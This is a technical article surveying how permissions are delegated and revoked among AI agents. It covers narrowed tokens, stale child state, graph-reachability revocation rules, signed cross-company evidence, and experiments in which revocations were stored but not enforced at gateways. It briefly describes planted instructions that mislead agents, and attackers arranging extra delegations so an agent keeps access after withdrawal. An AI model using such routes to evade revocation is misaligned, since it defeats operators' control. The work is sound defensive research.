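Dantuluri and Sundi found that three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, meet none of the eight requirements by default, so developers have to add them all. MCP's authorization specification does better, with short-lived tokens and partial support for several other requirements, but it does not narrow permission at each delegation. The paper rates MCP's support for revocation inconsistently, once as partial and once as none. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code for CrewAI and AutoGen and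 read the specification for MCP.

The two researchers also built a broker that, for each delegation, exchanges the parent's token for a narrower, short-lived one that works only for the child. Revoking a token also invalidates those below it. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised child could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held its parent's broad token. The 1.5 reflects the size of the tasks in the simulation. The more useful finding is that the number of actions a child could perform matched the size of its task. Both researchers work at VotalAI, which sells software of this kind, and they have not released the broker or tested it with a live model.

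### State that goes stale after a child starts

A new child receives text as well as access: instructions, notes and sometimes the parent's whole conversation. Cai and colleagues model a group of agents as a tree. Each agent has a role and a set of abilities, such as starting or stopping other agents, and each child inherits all, part or none of its parent's memory. (Each child has exactly one parent, so S, which has two, would not fit.) They define three invariants, rules that a correct system must never break:

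- An agent may stop only its direct children, while the main agent may stop any agent.
- A child's memory contains no more than its type of inheritance allows.
- A child can use only the tools that its role permits.

They then examined OpenClaw and two other open-source programs, Hermes and Agent Zero, and found four classes of fault.

| Fault | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| child inherits too much memory | it receives the parent's full context | it receives only what the parent puts in its starting instructions |
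| child has too many tools | it gets nearly all of them, whatever its role | no formal limit by role, but harder to exploit |
| state goes stale | yes | yes |
| child can stop a sibling | yes | no, because they lack the type of child involved |

Stale state affects all three programs, and correct permissions do not prevent it. Suppose P starts R at second 5 with instructions to collect supplier 114's bank details. At second 10, the manager tells P to leave them out. R works from a copy of P's instructions made at second 5, so it keeps collecting the bank details. R's token stays valid, as it does when P drops a supplier from the report.

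This is more serious when P's notes contain a planted instruction, because R keeps its copy and may still follow it after someone deletes the original. Giving R a smaller excerpt of the notes makes R less likely to receive the instruction, but even a short excerpt can go out of date. Information also fails to travel from R to P. In one demonstration, an agent recorded that a shared file was safe while another agent changed it, and the outdated verdict stayed on record.

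Cai and colleagues propose a shared log to which the software adds an entry whenever a parent changes or withdraws something. Before acting on an instruction, the child checks the log for any withdrawal made since it started. A misled model might ignore the result, so they suggest a stronger version in which ordinary software makes the check and rejects any change based on outdated information. That would work for R only if P recorded the manager's correction promptly.

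Cai and colleagues reproduced the faults in OpenClaw with models from five other companies, but did not measure how often they occur in normal use. They explain how the log and their other defences would have stopped each fault, but did not measure how well a finished system performs.

### What the child has already read

Suppose an administrator revokes R's token at second 10. R's next call fails, but the results of its first 200 calls are still in the model's input, along with everything P told it at the start. R can still repeat a supplier's bank details to M without calling the invoice tool again. Issuing a narrower token would not remove this text either, since it restricts only future calls.

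The platform can end R and delete its memory and notes, but this contains the information only if R has not already passed it on. The platform can also stop the information from leaving, for example by blocking external messages from any agent that has read an invoice. If R has read a password, the company can change it so that R's copy is useless. It cannot do that with a negotiated price or the name of a supplier under investigation.

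Limiting what a child learns in the first place is therefore safer. Cai and colleagues propose dividing P's memory into labelled parts and giving each child only the parts its role may see. This depends on correct labels, and the paper leaves the labelling to future work. Once M has sent text to T, the manager's company can only ask T's company to delete it, and cannot check whether T or U still has a copy.

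## Which agents should lose access when one delegation is withdrawn

Withdrawing a delegation quickly doesn't help if the message names the wrong agents. Suppose the finance manager decides to deliver the supplier report in person, so P withdraws its delegation to M. M should lose the access P gave it, but M also passed permission, directly or indirectly, to S, T and U. R separately authorises S to convert currencies. T and U run at another company, and the manager's company has no record of U.

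Engineers use the word "revoke" for at least four different acts:

- Revoking a credential invalidates one token. S may hold two, one through R and one through M, and can keep working with the other.
- Revoking an agent takes away everything it holds, whoever granted it. This makes sense if someone has stolen S's private key.
- Revoking a subtree removes an agent and every agent below it. Starting at M, this removes M, S, T and U.
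- Revoking a delegation edge withdraws a single grant. If M withdraws its grant to S, R's grant still stands.

### A classification from databases

Database users have long been able to pass permissions on to one another, so database designers faced this question well before AI agents existed. In 2001, Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera classified the possible answers. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain the classification as three separate choices. Applied to the supplier report, they look like this:

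| Choice | Narrower option | Wider option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: does the revocation spread? | local: M loses access, but T and U keep theirs | global: T and U lose access too |
| Dominance: what happens to other parties' grants? | weak: M withdraws its grant to S, and R's grant stands | strong: P removes S's access, including the grants from R and M, since both depend on P |
| Resilience: can someone grant the access again? | delete: yes, the old grant simply disappears | negative: no, a recorded ban overrules new grants until someone lifts it |

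Three choices with two options each make eight kinds of revocation. The right one depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and Casini compare an employee who moves to another post with one who has abused their rights. Colleagues should keep the rights they received from the first employee but lose those they received from the second. Similarly, if P only wants to replace M with a faster mailer, a local revocation lets T finish its translation. But if a planted instruction misled M, its decision to involve T is also suspect.

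A local revocation leaves T without a grantor, so the system has to attach T's permission to someone further up the delegation chain, such as P. P would then be vouching for an agent at another company that it may never have assessed.

The exact definitions matter because, as Cramer and Casini found, the result of a strong, global deletion under the 2001 definitions can depend on timing. Suppose P has authorised both M and S, and M is about to authorise S as well. If P revokes M's access before M makes that grant, S keeps its access, but if P does so just afterwards, S loses all access, including what P gave it directly. Among agents that make 20 calls a second, the order would be largely a matter of chance.

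### One surviving path from a root

According to *REVOKE*, a manual page for the widely used database PostgreSQL, if users A and B have both granted C the same privilege, A can withdraw only its own grant, so C keeps the privilege through B. If a user who would lose a privilege has passed it on, PostgreSQL refuses the command unless it includes CASCADE, which also withdraws any privileges that depended on the lost one.

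*VERA* (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents; Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes much the same rule for agents. An agent keeps its access if at least one path of valid delegation edges still leads to it from a root. A root is a party whose authority the gateways accept without checking who delegated it, here the finance manager.

Let G be the whole graph of agents and delegations, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that someone could get to by starting at a root and following the arrows. When a party withdraws edge e, the agents that should lose access are

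reach(G) − reach(G without e)

or in words, every agent that had a path before the withdrawal and has none after it.

These are exactly the agents whose every path used e. If an agent is in the set, it has no path left once e is removed, so all its earlier paths used e. Conversely, if an agent was reachable only by paths that used e, removing e breaks all of them, so the agent was in reach(G) but is not in reach(G without e). Software can find the set by searching the graph twice, once with the edge and once without it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

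A valid delegation to an agent is not enough unless it is part of a path of valid delegations from the manager. After P withdraws its delegation to M, M's delegation to T still stands, but M has no access left to pass on, so T no longer has such a path.

The path also has to carry the permission in question. Liu and colleagues tie each delegation to a particular resource and action. If R let S convert invoice amounts and M let it convert totals in the draft report, withdrawing M's grant should end S's access to the draft and leave its access to the invoices. (Any work that S has already begun for M must stop or move to R's authorisation, which is a separate step.)

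The rule also assumes that a delegated permission depends on the delegator's own permission. *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* (Aucher, Barker and colleagues) distinguishes delegation by proxy, where the recipient acts through the delegator, from delegation that creates a new and independent privilege. A token exchange can easily create an independent privilege by accident unless the issuer records which token each new token came from.

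### Removing too much or too little

A subtree cascade revokes access for the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it. A company can also limit the cascade to agents it runs itself. The table compares both approaches with VERA's rule.

| Withdrawn edge | Should lose access under VERA's rule | Subtree cascade removes | Cascade within the manager's company removes |
|---|---|---|---|
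| P→M | M, T, U | M, S, T, U | M, S |
| P→R | R | R, S | R, S |
| M→S | nobody | S | S |
| M→T | T, U | T, U | nobody |

Over-revocation means an agent loses access it should have kept. When P withdraws its delegation to M, the subtree cascade also removes S, so R can no longer convert currencies and the report stalls. Under-revocation means an agent keeps access it should have lost. The cascade within the manager's company makes both mistakes, since it removes S but lets T and U keep their access.

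Over-revocation can go unnoticed for a long time, even in mature software. PostgreSQL's developers intended cascading revocation to spare anyone who still held the privilege through another grant. Lane's *Fix cascading privilege revoke to notice when privileges are still held* reports that the code for this had never worked, and that the cascade had been wrong since version 8.0.

When every agent has a single parent, as in Parakhin's chain of banking agents, a subtree cascade and VERA's rule give the same result. Some agent designs avoid the difficulty by allowing each agent only one parent. In the agent protocol *InterSAGE* (2026), a parent obtains a narrower credential for each child, and revoking the parent's credential invalidates all those below it. The protocol also prevents delegation between different customers' systems. These restrictions leave far fewer ways to make either mistake,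 but the supplier report would have to change to fit them. Either S would need separate credentials for R and M, or R and M would each need their own converter. M could not delegate to T.

### Several withdrawals at once

Suppose the company finds a fault in how S rounds amounts, so R and M both withdraw their delegations to it. Withdrawing either delegation alone would leave S with a path through the other, so no agent would lose access. A program that works out the two results separately and combines them would therefore remove no agent, even though S has no path left after both withdrawals.

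The correct calculation removes the whole set of withdrawn edges, W, before searching the graph again:

reach(G) − reach(G without W)

Handling the withdrawals one after another also works, as long as each calculation starts from the graph left by the previous one. The error appears when both calculations start from the original graph, which could easily happen if two machines process the withdrawals at the same time.

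Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, where many agents had several parents. They picked nearly 40,000 sets of two to four edges that led into shared agents. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases per graph, and up to five agents in the worst case. They chose sets likely to cause the problem, so the 21% figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in real workflows. But companies do withdraw several delegations together after a stolen key or a faulty policy, and missing an agent then would be especially harmful.

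### What the issuer has to remember

A list of current permissions is not enough to apply the rule. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases in which an organisation authorises agent 1, which authorises agent 2 to export data. In one case, the organisation has also authorised agent 2 directly. Both cases have the same current permissions, and delegation paths connect the same parties in both. If the organisation then withdraws its grant to agent 1, agent 2 may continue only in the case where the organisation also authorised it directly.

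The number of grant histories that look identical now but can require different decisions later grows very quickly with the number of agents. Suppose N agents form a line below the root, with each authorising the next. A shortcut is an extra grant that skips at least one agent in the line. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom, because the line already connects everyone. But if someone later withdraws every other grant to the agent at the end of a shortcut, that agent keeps its access only if the shortcut exists. Each shortcut can be present or absent, so there are at least 2^(N(N − 1)/2) such histories, or 32,768 for the six agents in the supplier report.

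An exact record takes little storage. It needs at least one bit for every possible shortcut, and about N² bits are enough for N agents. For 200 agents and one permission, that is between 2.5 and 5 kilobytes, not counting names, times and signatures. The greater risk is that a designer keeps only the conclusion, such as "S may convert currencies", and discards the grants that led to it.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions from a short extract of past events. They gave four models 16 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. With the extract alone, the models answered both cases correctly in at most two pairs. When trusted software also supplied its decision, they got both right in 15 or 16. The low scores partly reflect the design, since in a related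 test with GPT-5.6 the two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have told the cases apart. Still, P's notes would be a poor basis for deciding whether S has access, when ordinary software can work it out from a complete record of grants.

The issuer also needs a policy for restored delegations. If P later authorises M again, M's old delegation to T may still be stored. Choi and colleagues describe one policy that keeps such grants so that they can become effective again, and another that deletes them as soon as the grantor loses its own access. Keeping them lets the translation resume without further work. Deleting them is safer if an attacker influenced M's choice of T, because M then has to choose again.

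### The blind spot between companies

The manager's company cannot determine that U should lose access if it doesn't know U exists. Existing tools give little help because, as Liu and colleagues point out, OAuth revocation happens at the issuer that created the token, and a SPIFFE trust domain manages only its own credentials. The manager's company can make its own gateways refuse calls that rely on M's permission, but it cannot stop T and U from using tools at T's company.

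VERA's answer is for each company to sign its part of the graph, so that another company can check a claimed result without asking a central service. If P withdraws its delegation to M, the manager's company might claim that M, T and U lose access. It sends three kinds of evidence:

1. For each agent that keeps its access (P, R and S), a path of signed and unrevoked edges from the manager.
2. For each agent that loses access, a complete list of the delegations it has accepted, signed by the company that runs it.
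3. A signed roster of every agent that had access before the withdrawal.

T's company verifies the signatures and confirms that every agent on the roster either keeps or loses its access. It then checks that every unrevoked delegation to M, T or U comes from another agent in that group, as M's delegation to T does. Any other valid path from the manager to T would have to include an unrevoked delegation from outside the group, and that delegation would be on one of the signed lists. If no such delegation appears, all three agents have lost every path from the manager.

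The signed lists prevent a company from hiding a surviving grant to cut off an agent that should keep its access. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the checker rejected all 40 attempts to do this. Checking the evidence for 2,000 agents took just under half a second, most of it spent on signatures. A company runs this check once per revocation, so it does not slow every call.

However, the result is exact only for the graph that the checker has seen. If T's company never registers its delegation to U, U is missing from the roster and the checker can't detect the omission from the evidence. T's company could still remove U after learning that T has lost access, but the manager's company has to trust T's company to do so.

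Liu and colleagues leave three problems unsolved. A company that has not yet received news of the withdrawal will calculate correctly but get the old result. A dishonest company can sign contradictory records, for example telling one partner that it has accepted a delegation and another that it has not. Finally, to show that S keeps its access, the manager's company has to disclose that R exists and delegated to S, although T's company may have no legitimate reason to know either. The evidence is about a third smaller than the full signed graph, so it reduces this disclosure but does not prevent it.

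### How much the choice of rule matters in practice

For their main test, Liu and colleagues used LangGraph to build seven workflows and 18 variants of a customer-support task, and ran each of these 25 designs 20 times. The software recorded which agent called which and turned these calls into 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 designs, at least one agent had several parents, and in eight, agents at different organisations shared another agent.

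The researchers then withdrew 1,960 delegations, one at a time, and compared the results with VERA's rule.

| Method | Withdrawals with the same result as VERA's rule | Shared agents that kept their access |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 1,960 of 1,960 | 320 of 320 |
| Subtree cascade | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | not reported |

VERA's rule gets a perfect score in the first row because it defines the correct answers for this comparison. The other two rows show how often common methods depart from that rule in these workflows. The cascade within one organisation missed agents in all 880 withdrawals that should have affected another organisation. The 20 runs of each design were repeats, so the 320 shared-agent cases amount to only about 16 different ones. The repeats show that the recording software behaves consistently, but they don't show how varied real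 workflows are.

Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, so the share with several parents is weak evidence of how common such graphs are. They also extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of these graphs contained a step with more than one predecessor. But the graphs show the order in which steps can run, and a step does not necessarily receive permission from the one before it. Most also contained loops, so the researchers could apply their test directly to only 18. In those 18, a subtree cascade gave a different result from VERA's rule for 55% of the edges.

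The random graphs are harder but less realistic tests. In one set, modelled on networks where a few members have very many connections, the subtree cascade removed too many agents every time. The average excess ranged from about six agents in the smallest and sparsest graphs to about 80 in the largest and densest. These figures show that the damage can grow with the size of the graph, but not how often companies will face it. Measuring that would require delegation records from systems in ordinary use, which Liu and colleagues did not have.

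### When one path should not be enough

VERA's rule treats any one of an agent's parents as sufficient for access. But many companies require several people to approve a sensitive action. Suppose M may email the report only if both the finance manager and the privacy officer agree. If the officer withdraws, a path from the manager to M remains, so the rule would let M keep its access. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different calculation.

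Zhu and Wang provide one. For each agent, the system stores the smallest sets of approvals that are sufficient together. If M needs the manager and the officer, or else the managing director alone, its sets are

{manager, officer} and {director}

M keeps its access as long as at least one set is complete. When the officer withdraws, the first set fails, and M can continue only if the director has approved. If any two of three managers must agree, the sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. If every set has a single member, the method comes close to VERA's rule. Zhu and Wang warn against removing an agent as soon as it loses any approval, which would stop work that has independent support, and against keeping it as long as any approval remains, which would let it act without a complete set.

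A suspected compromise is a better reason to depart from the rule. If a planted instruction misled M, M may have passed it to S. S still has a valid path through R, so VERA's rule leaves it running, possibly with the planted text in its input. The rule depends on permissions, whereas Airlock, Zhan and colleagues' containment system, tracks what each agent has read. Until someone has examined S, an operator could reasonably suspend M's whole subtree. R would lose currency conversion for up to 40 seconds, which is minor compared with sending supplier payments to a false account. If S served hundreds of other tasks, the operator would have more reason to keep it running.

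An attacker could also prepare for the rule. Before anyone notices a problem, M might persuade R to delegate to T as well. When P then withdraws its delegation to M, T still has a path through R, and U has one through T. Withdrawing R's delegation to T helps only until M or another misled agent arranges another.

The negative revocations in the 2001 classification address this attack. P could record a ban on T that overrules every grant from agents that depend on P, including R and M. But Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues found in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that, under the 2001 definitions, several bans could interact so that an agent kept its access even though every path to it ran through someone who had banned it. A safe definition exists, but deciding who has access under it is NP-complete, so the computing time of every known method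 grows very steeply in the worst case. Limiting the length of delegation chains or giving every agent a single parent makes the problem manageable. The supplier report is too small to need either limit, but a platform with thousands of connected agents might need one.

Bans also make wrongful revocations easier to undo. Suppose the company gives a monitoring agent the right to revoke any other agent's access, and an attacker takes control of the monitor. If its revocations delete grants, someone has to reissue each deleted grant even after the company withdraws the monitor's right to revoke. Cramer and Casini would record such revocations as bans that lapse when their issuer loses the right to impose them.

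A ban on T does not stop an agent that replaces T under a new identity. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) observes that VERA and similar designs track delegations, but an agent that copies or replaces itself changes the identity those delegations refer to. For agents that last 40 seconds, a ban would therefore have to cover the template that creates them, or every agent that T's company runs.

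## How to tell that a revocation has taken effect everywhere

Determining that M, T and U should lose access does not stop any of them. After the issuer records the withdrawal, M can keep sending email through any gateway that has not been notified. The finance manager may need to know when M can no longer do so, for example before assuring a supplier that no copy of the report will go out. The existing standards for sending these notices mostly confirm that a message has arrived, which does not tell the manager whether M can still send email.

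### How the news travels

The Shared Signals Framework lets one system tell another about a change to a user, a device or a session. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) calls the sender a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. In the supplier report, the issuer would be the transmitter. A receiver can be part of a gateway, or a separate program that passes the information on to several gateways. The messages are short documents called security event tokens. The sender usually signs them, and despite their name they do not give access to anything.

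*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight kinds of event, such as a changed password or a device that no longer meets company rules. The relevant one for revocation is "session revoked", which signals that the sender has revoked the session identified in the message. The message also names the sender and the intended recipient, and it can include the time of the revocation.

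It can be hard to name one short-lived agent in such a message. The framework has a format that identifies a single token, but compatible software does not have to support it. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft list of minimum features, requires only formats that name a subject by email address or by an identifier at a particular issuer. If R has no identifier of its own, the event would have to name the finance manager and could then end every session that the manager's agents have open.

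The framework can deliver events by push or by poll. In push delivery, which Backman, Jones and colleagues, in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, standardised as RFC 8935, the steps are:

1. The issuer sends the event to the receiver's address.
2. The receiver checks that the event is genuine, addressed to it and from a sender it accepts.
3. The receiver stores the event and immediately replies with the code 202, meaning "accepted".
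4. The receiver acts on the event, for example by instructing its gateways to refuse M's token.

The receiver replies before acting on the event so that the issuer does not have to wait. Once it has replied, the receiver cannot count on the issuer to send the event again.

In poll delivery, the receiver requests new events from the issuer and acknowledges them in a later request. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, 2020) likewise recommends acknowledging an event before acting on it. Once the event is acknowledged, the issuer may delete its copy. Under both standards, a receiver may ignore events that are not relevant to it, because an event is a statement and not a command. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each pair of organisations decide whether the receiver must enforce an event or may treat it only as information.

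Events can also go missing before they reach the receiver. If the issuer pauses delivery to a receiver, it should keep the events that accumulate but may drop some, and if it disables delivery, it keeps none. Either side can test delivery by triggering a message called a verification event. A successful test shows that messages reach the receiver and that the receiver can verify their signatures, but it does not check the gateways behind the receiver.

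### Asking an issuer to revoke everything a user has

CAEP events usually go from the issuer to other services. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) describes a request in the other direction, which a security tool or an outside login service sends to an issuer to revoke all of one user's tokens. The issuer must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it creates new tokens. If P, R and M all have tokens in the finance manager's name, one request covers all three.

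Parecki recommends, but does not require, that the issuer also invalidate access tokens, because this may be impossible for self-contained ones. A 204 response means the issuer has accepted the request and begun revoking, so R's access token may still work at that point.

Parecki acknowledges that some callers need to know when the process is finished. The issuer may, but need not, send them a "session revoked" event once it has revoked all the user's tokens and started requiring a new login. This event concerns the issuer's own work and does not require a report from any gateway.

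### What each standard counts as success

The standards are at different stages. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP as final specifications in September 2025. The interoperability profile is still a draft. Its public review opened on 27 July, but on 15 September the working group decided to revise the text and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). Parecki's proposal, an individual submission that the Internet Engineering Task Force never endorsed, expired at the end of August 2026, six months after its last revision.

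| Signal | Status in early October 2026 | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| CAEP "session revoked" event | final specification | the sender has revoked the session |
| reply to a verification event | final specification | messages reach the receiver |
| push reply 202 | internet standards track | the receiver has checked and stored the event |
| poll acknowledgement | internet standards track | the receiver has checked the event and taken over responsibility for keeping it |
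| Global Token Revocation reply 204 | expired draft | the issuer has begun revoking |
| Global Token Revocation completion notice | optional part of the same draft | the issuer has finished revoking |

None of these signals shows that a gateway has refused a call. The draft interoperability profile does not solve this problem, because it requires receivers to accept events but not to report what happened next.

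Work on events for agents is at an early stage. In a discussion recorded in the OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2025), one participant wanted events to identify both the agent and the person it was working for. Olivier, writing about the foundation's authorization work, reports that the Shared Signals group is extending both specifications to cover agents.

### Six stages from the issuer to the effect

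Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages. Applied to M's permission to send mail, they are:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | the issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | the transmitter has put a signed event in its queue |
| C2 | the receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | the receiver has checked the event and stored it durably |
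| C4 | every gateway that might accept M's token has installed a refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | no email has gone out through any of those gateways during a chosen period after the revocation |

They call the revocation complete if

C0 and, for every gateway g, C4(g) and C5(g, W)

where W is the chosen period. The formula leaves out C1, C2 and C3 because they only record progress. A gateway that learned of the revocation by some other route would be just as safe.

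C5 requires evidence from outside the gateway, because a faulty gateway might log a refusal and still let the email through. The company should therefore check what the mail server delivered. The period W has to be finite, since nobody can observe all future calls.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies these rules. Before the test, an operator lists the gateways, the expected calls and the period, and cannot change them afterwards. The monitor returns one of four verdicts: complete within these limits, partly enforced, not enough evidence, or violated. A verdict of violated is permanent. If an email goes out a second before the gateway's receipt arrives, the receipt shows that the gateway now refuses M's calls, but the revocation still failed to prevent that email.

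The monitor passed all 14 of its prepared tests. Eight of them tested the verdict itself, and the revocation was complete in only one of those eight. A simpler rule that counts a revocation as complete once the receiver has stored it would have declared all eight complete. A rule that waits for every gateway's receipt would still have given five wrong verdicts, for instance where an effect had already happened or the observation period was still open. The researchers designed these cases around their own definition of completion, so the counts illustrate how the rules differ but do not measure how often each rule fails in practice.

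Collecting the evidence delays the verdict but not the refusals, so M would already have lost its access while the manager waited for confirmation. On a single machine, saving receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, and saving 10,000 observations of effects took 10.2 seconds.

"Everywhere" in such a verdict means every gateway on the list. The manager's company can list its own gateways, but T uses tools behind gateways at another company. The standards would allow T's company to acknowledge the event without sharing its gateway records. To get a verdict that covers T, the manager's company would need T's company to disclose which gateways might accept the permission and to forward their receipts.

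### Why a stored event does not prove enforcement

Liu and colleagues also prove that no monitor can reliably recognise completion from evidence that ends at C3. The proof compares two possible courses of events, which for M could look like this:

- In the healthy case, the issuer records the revocation and sends an event. The receiver stores it, acknowledges it and instructs the mail gateway, which refuses M's next email.
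- In the faulty case, the issuer and the receiver do exactly the same, but the instruction to the mail gateway gets lost. The gateway still relies on its earlier decision, and M's next email goes out.

The records up to storage are identical in the healthy and faulty cases, so a monitor that uses only those records must give the same result for both. It will either wrongly report that the revocation is complete in the faulty case or fail to report completion in the healthy one. Better signatures or more detailed logs at the issuer would not help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

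To solve this problem, the monitor can collect evidence from the gateways and the mail server; C4 and C5 add this evidence. Alternatively, the company can rely on an additional guarantee, for example that every instruction reaches its gateway within two seconds, or that a gateway refuses calls when it has received no recent news.

The proof rules out certainty, but a stored event may still be good evidence that a revocation has taken effect. If only one instruction in a million got lost, a company could reasonably treat a revocation as complete for harmless calls once the event was stored. But it would first have to collect receipts for a while to find out how often instructions get lost.

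### An experiment with one blocked receiver

To test this on real machines, Liu and colleagues rented 16 computers from Amazon Web Services. Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, was the issuer and pushed CAEP events. Two receivers, A and B, each passed the events on to four gateways. The eight gateways sat in front of a file store and a database.

The researchers prepared 225 calls, each of which would create one file or one database row if a gateway accepted it. They assigned each call to a gateway in advance, with 113 calls behind receiver A and 112 behind receiver B. In each round, they created a session, ended it in Keycloak, waited for the event to spread and then sent all 225 calls. They counted the resulting files and rows instead of relying on the gateways' responses.

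The fault was a network rule on receiver B that blocked only its instructions to its own gateways. Receiver B could still receive events from Keycloak, and the gateways could still receive calls. A general network failure would also have stopped the calls, so the absence of new files would not have been evidence of revocation.

The experiment had 30 blocks, each with normal delivery, the fault and a recovery after the researchers removed the fault.

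| Condition | Receiver B's reply | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls accepted per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal delivery | 202, event stored | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |
| fault | 202, event stored | 0 of 4 | 112 of 225 |
| recovery | event still stored | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |

Under the fault, receiver B gave the same reply as under normal delivery, and Keycloak had no sign that anything was wrong. Yet all 112 calls behind receiver B succeeded in each of the 30 blocks, and each call created its file or row, for a total of 3,360 unauthorised changes. The researchers repeated the whole experiment on a separately installed set of 16 computers and got the same counts.

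Of the 225 calls, 112 (49.78%) went through because of how the researchers assigned them. Receiver B served half of the gateways, which handled about half of the calls. If it had served only one gateway with 28 calls, the share would have been 12.4%. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a receiver cannot reach its gateways, not how often that occurs. For the same reason, the 60 identical blocks show that the set-up works consistently but do not make the percentage more informative.

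Keycloak correctly recorded that the receiver had accepted the event, so the fault was not a defect in Keycloak. However, Keycloak's support for these events was still experimental, and the researchers wrote the program that translated a Keycloak logout into the withdrawal of an agent's permission. A smaller test, run on one computer with different software for the policy checks and the fault, again let through 112 of the 225 calls.

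Once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed event, Keycloak no longer has it available for polling, so switching from push to poll would not have repaired the fault. Polling did work in a separate test, where the receiver passed its event on correctly and its gateway refused all 225 calls. A repair has to start from the missing receipts, or the gateways need another source to read revocations from directly.

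### A live agent under the same fault

The 225 calls in the main experiment came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran an agent from MCPMark, an existing tool-use benchmark, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini. The agent attempted ten file or database tasks, twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, a revocation delivered normally, and a revocation that the receiver stored but did not pass on. Each revocation came just after the agent's first tool call.

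| | Normal delivery | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls that the gateway accepted | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

With normal delivery, the gateway refused all 31 later calls. Under the fault, it accepted all 344, which led to 145 changes in 16 of the runs. The totals differ so much because agents usually gave up soon after a refusal but kept working while their calls succeeded. So the 31 refusals do not mean that the revocation prevented only 31 calls.

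Only 4 of the 60 runs completed their task according to the benchmark's check, so the results are better evidence about what an agent attempts after a revocation than about agents doing useful work. The results also come from one model and ten tasks, and a more capable model might keep trying for longer after a refusal or look for another tool.

### Two predictions that failed

Liu and colleagues set conditions for success before two other studies, and both studies failed to meet them.

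One simulation compared ten ways to spread revocations among 1,000 gateways when something blocks delivery to some of them. The researchers favoured a combination in which the issuer pushes events and gateways that miss one can get it from other gateways or from a shared log. With delivery blocked to 20% of the gateways, a revoked agent made on average 0.9 calls per gateway under this combination, compared with 50.5 when gateways only checked a log at intervals. With 50% blocked, the agent still made only 1.7 calls per gateway under the combination, but this took 9.5 messages per gateway, above the researchers' limit of 8.1. Checking only the log took 6.0 messages per gateway.

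The combination was still far better at stopping revoked calls, and a company might gladly accept one or two extra messages per gateway. But it did not meet the researchers' own condition for overhead, so they do not claim it is the best choice in general.

The other study tested whether a schedule based on the risk of each operation would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with one that treated all operations alike. Across 204 benchmark runs with 3,436 tool calls, it did not. The risk-based schedule did slightly worse on both measures, though the difference on the main one could easily have been due to chance. The agents also failed most of the tasks, so the result is only weak evidence against risk-based schedules.

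### Refusing calls without recent confirmation

A gateway can require regular confirmations from the issuer instead of just waiting for revocation notices. Every second, the issuer sends each gateway a confirmation stating which tokens it has revoked so far. Each confirmation is valid for h seconds after the issuer creates it. A gateway refuses all calls if its latest confirmation has expired. Engineers call this failing closed, while a gateway that keeps accepting calls without a valid confirmation fails open.

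This provides the guarantee that the proof lacked. Suppose the confirmations are valid for five seconds and the issuer lists M's token as revoked in every new one. A gateway refuses M as soon as it receives the next confirmation, or refuses everybody within five seconds if it doesn't receive one. The finance manager can rely on the revocation after five seconds, even without a receipt, provided the gateways follow the rule and their clocks agree with the issuer's. A small safety margin can cover clock differences.

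The rule resembles a very short token lifetime, but the agents do not have to renew anything. One confirmation per second covers all 200 copies of R at a gateway.

The drawback is that legitimate agents also lose access when the network fails. Suppose the connection between the issuer and the invoice gateway breaks for 30 seconds, just after a confirmation has arrived. The 200 copies of R together make 4,000 calls a second, and the gateway refuses all of them for 30 − h seconds, or for the whole 30 seconds if it has to check with the issuer before every call. If an administrator revokes one further copy just as the connection breaks, that copy can keep making 20 calls a second for h seconds.

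| How long a confirmation is valid | Legitimate calls refused | Calls by the revoked copy |
|---|---|---|
| the gateway asks before every call | 120,000 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 100,000 | 100 |
| 20 seconds | 40,000 | 400 |
| 30 seconds | 0 | 600 |

Shortening the period from 30 seconds to five prevents 500 calls by the revoked copy but also blocks 100,000 legitimate ones. The shorter period blocks legitimate calls in every outage of this length, but it helps only if someone revokes an agent during the outage.

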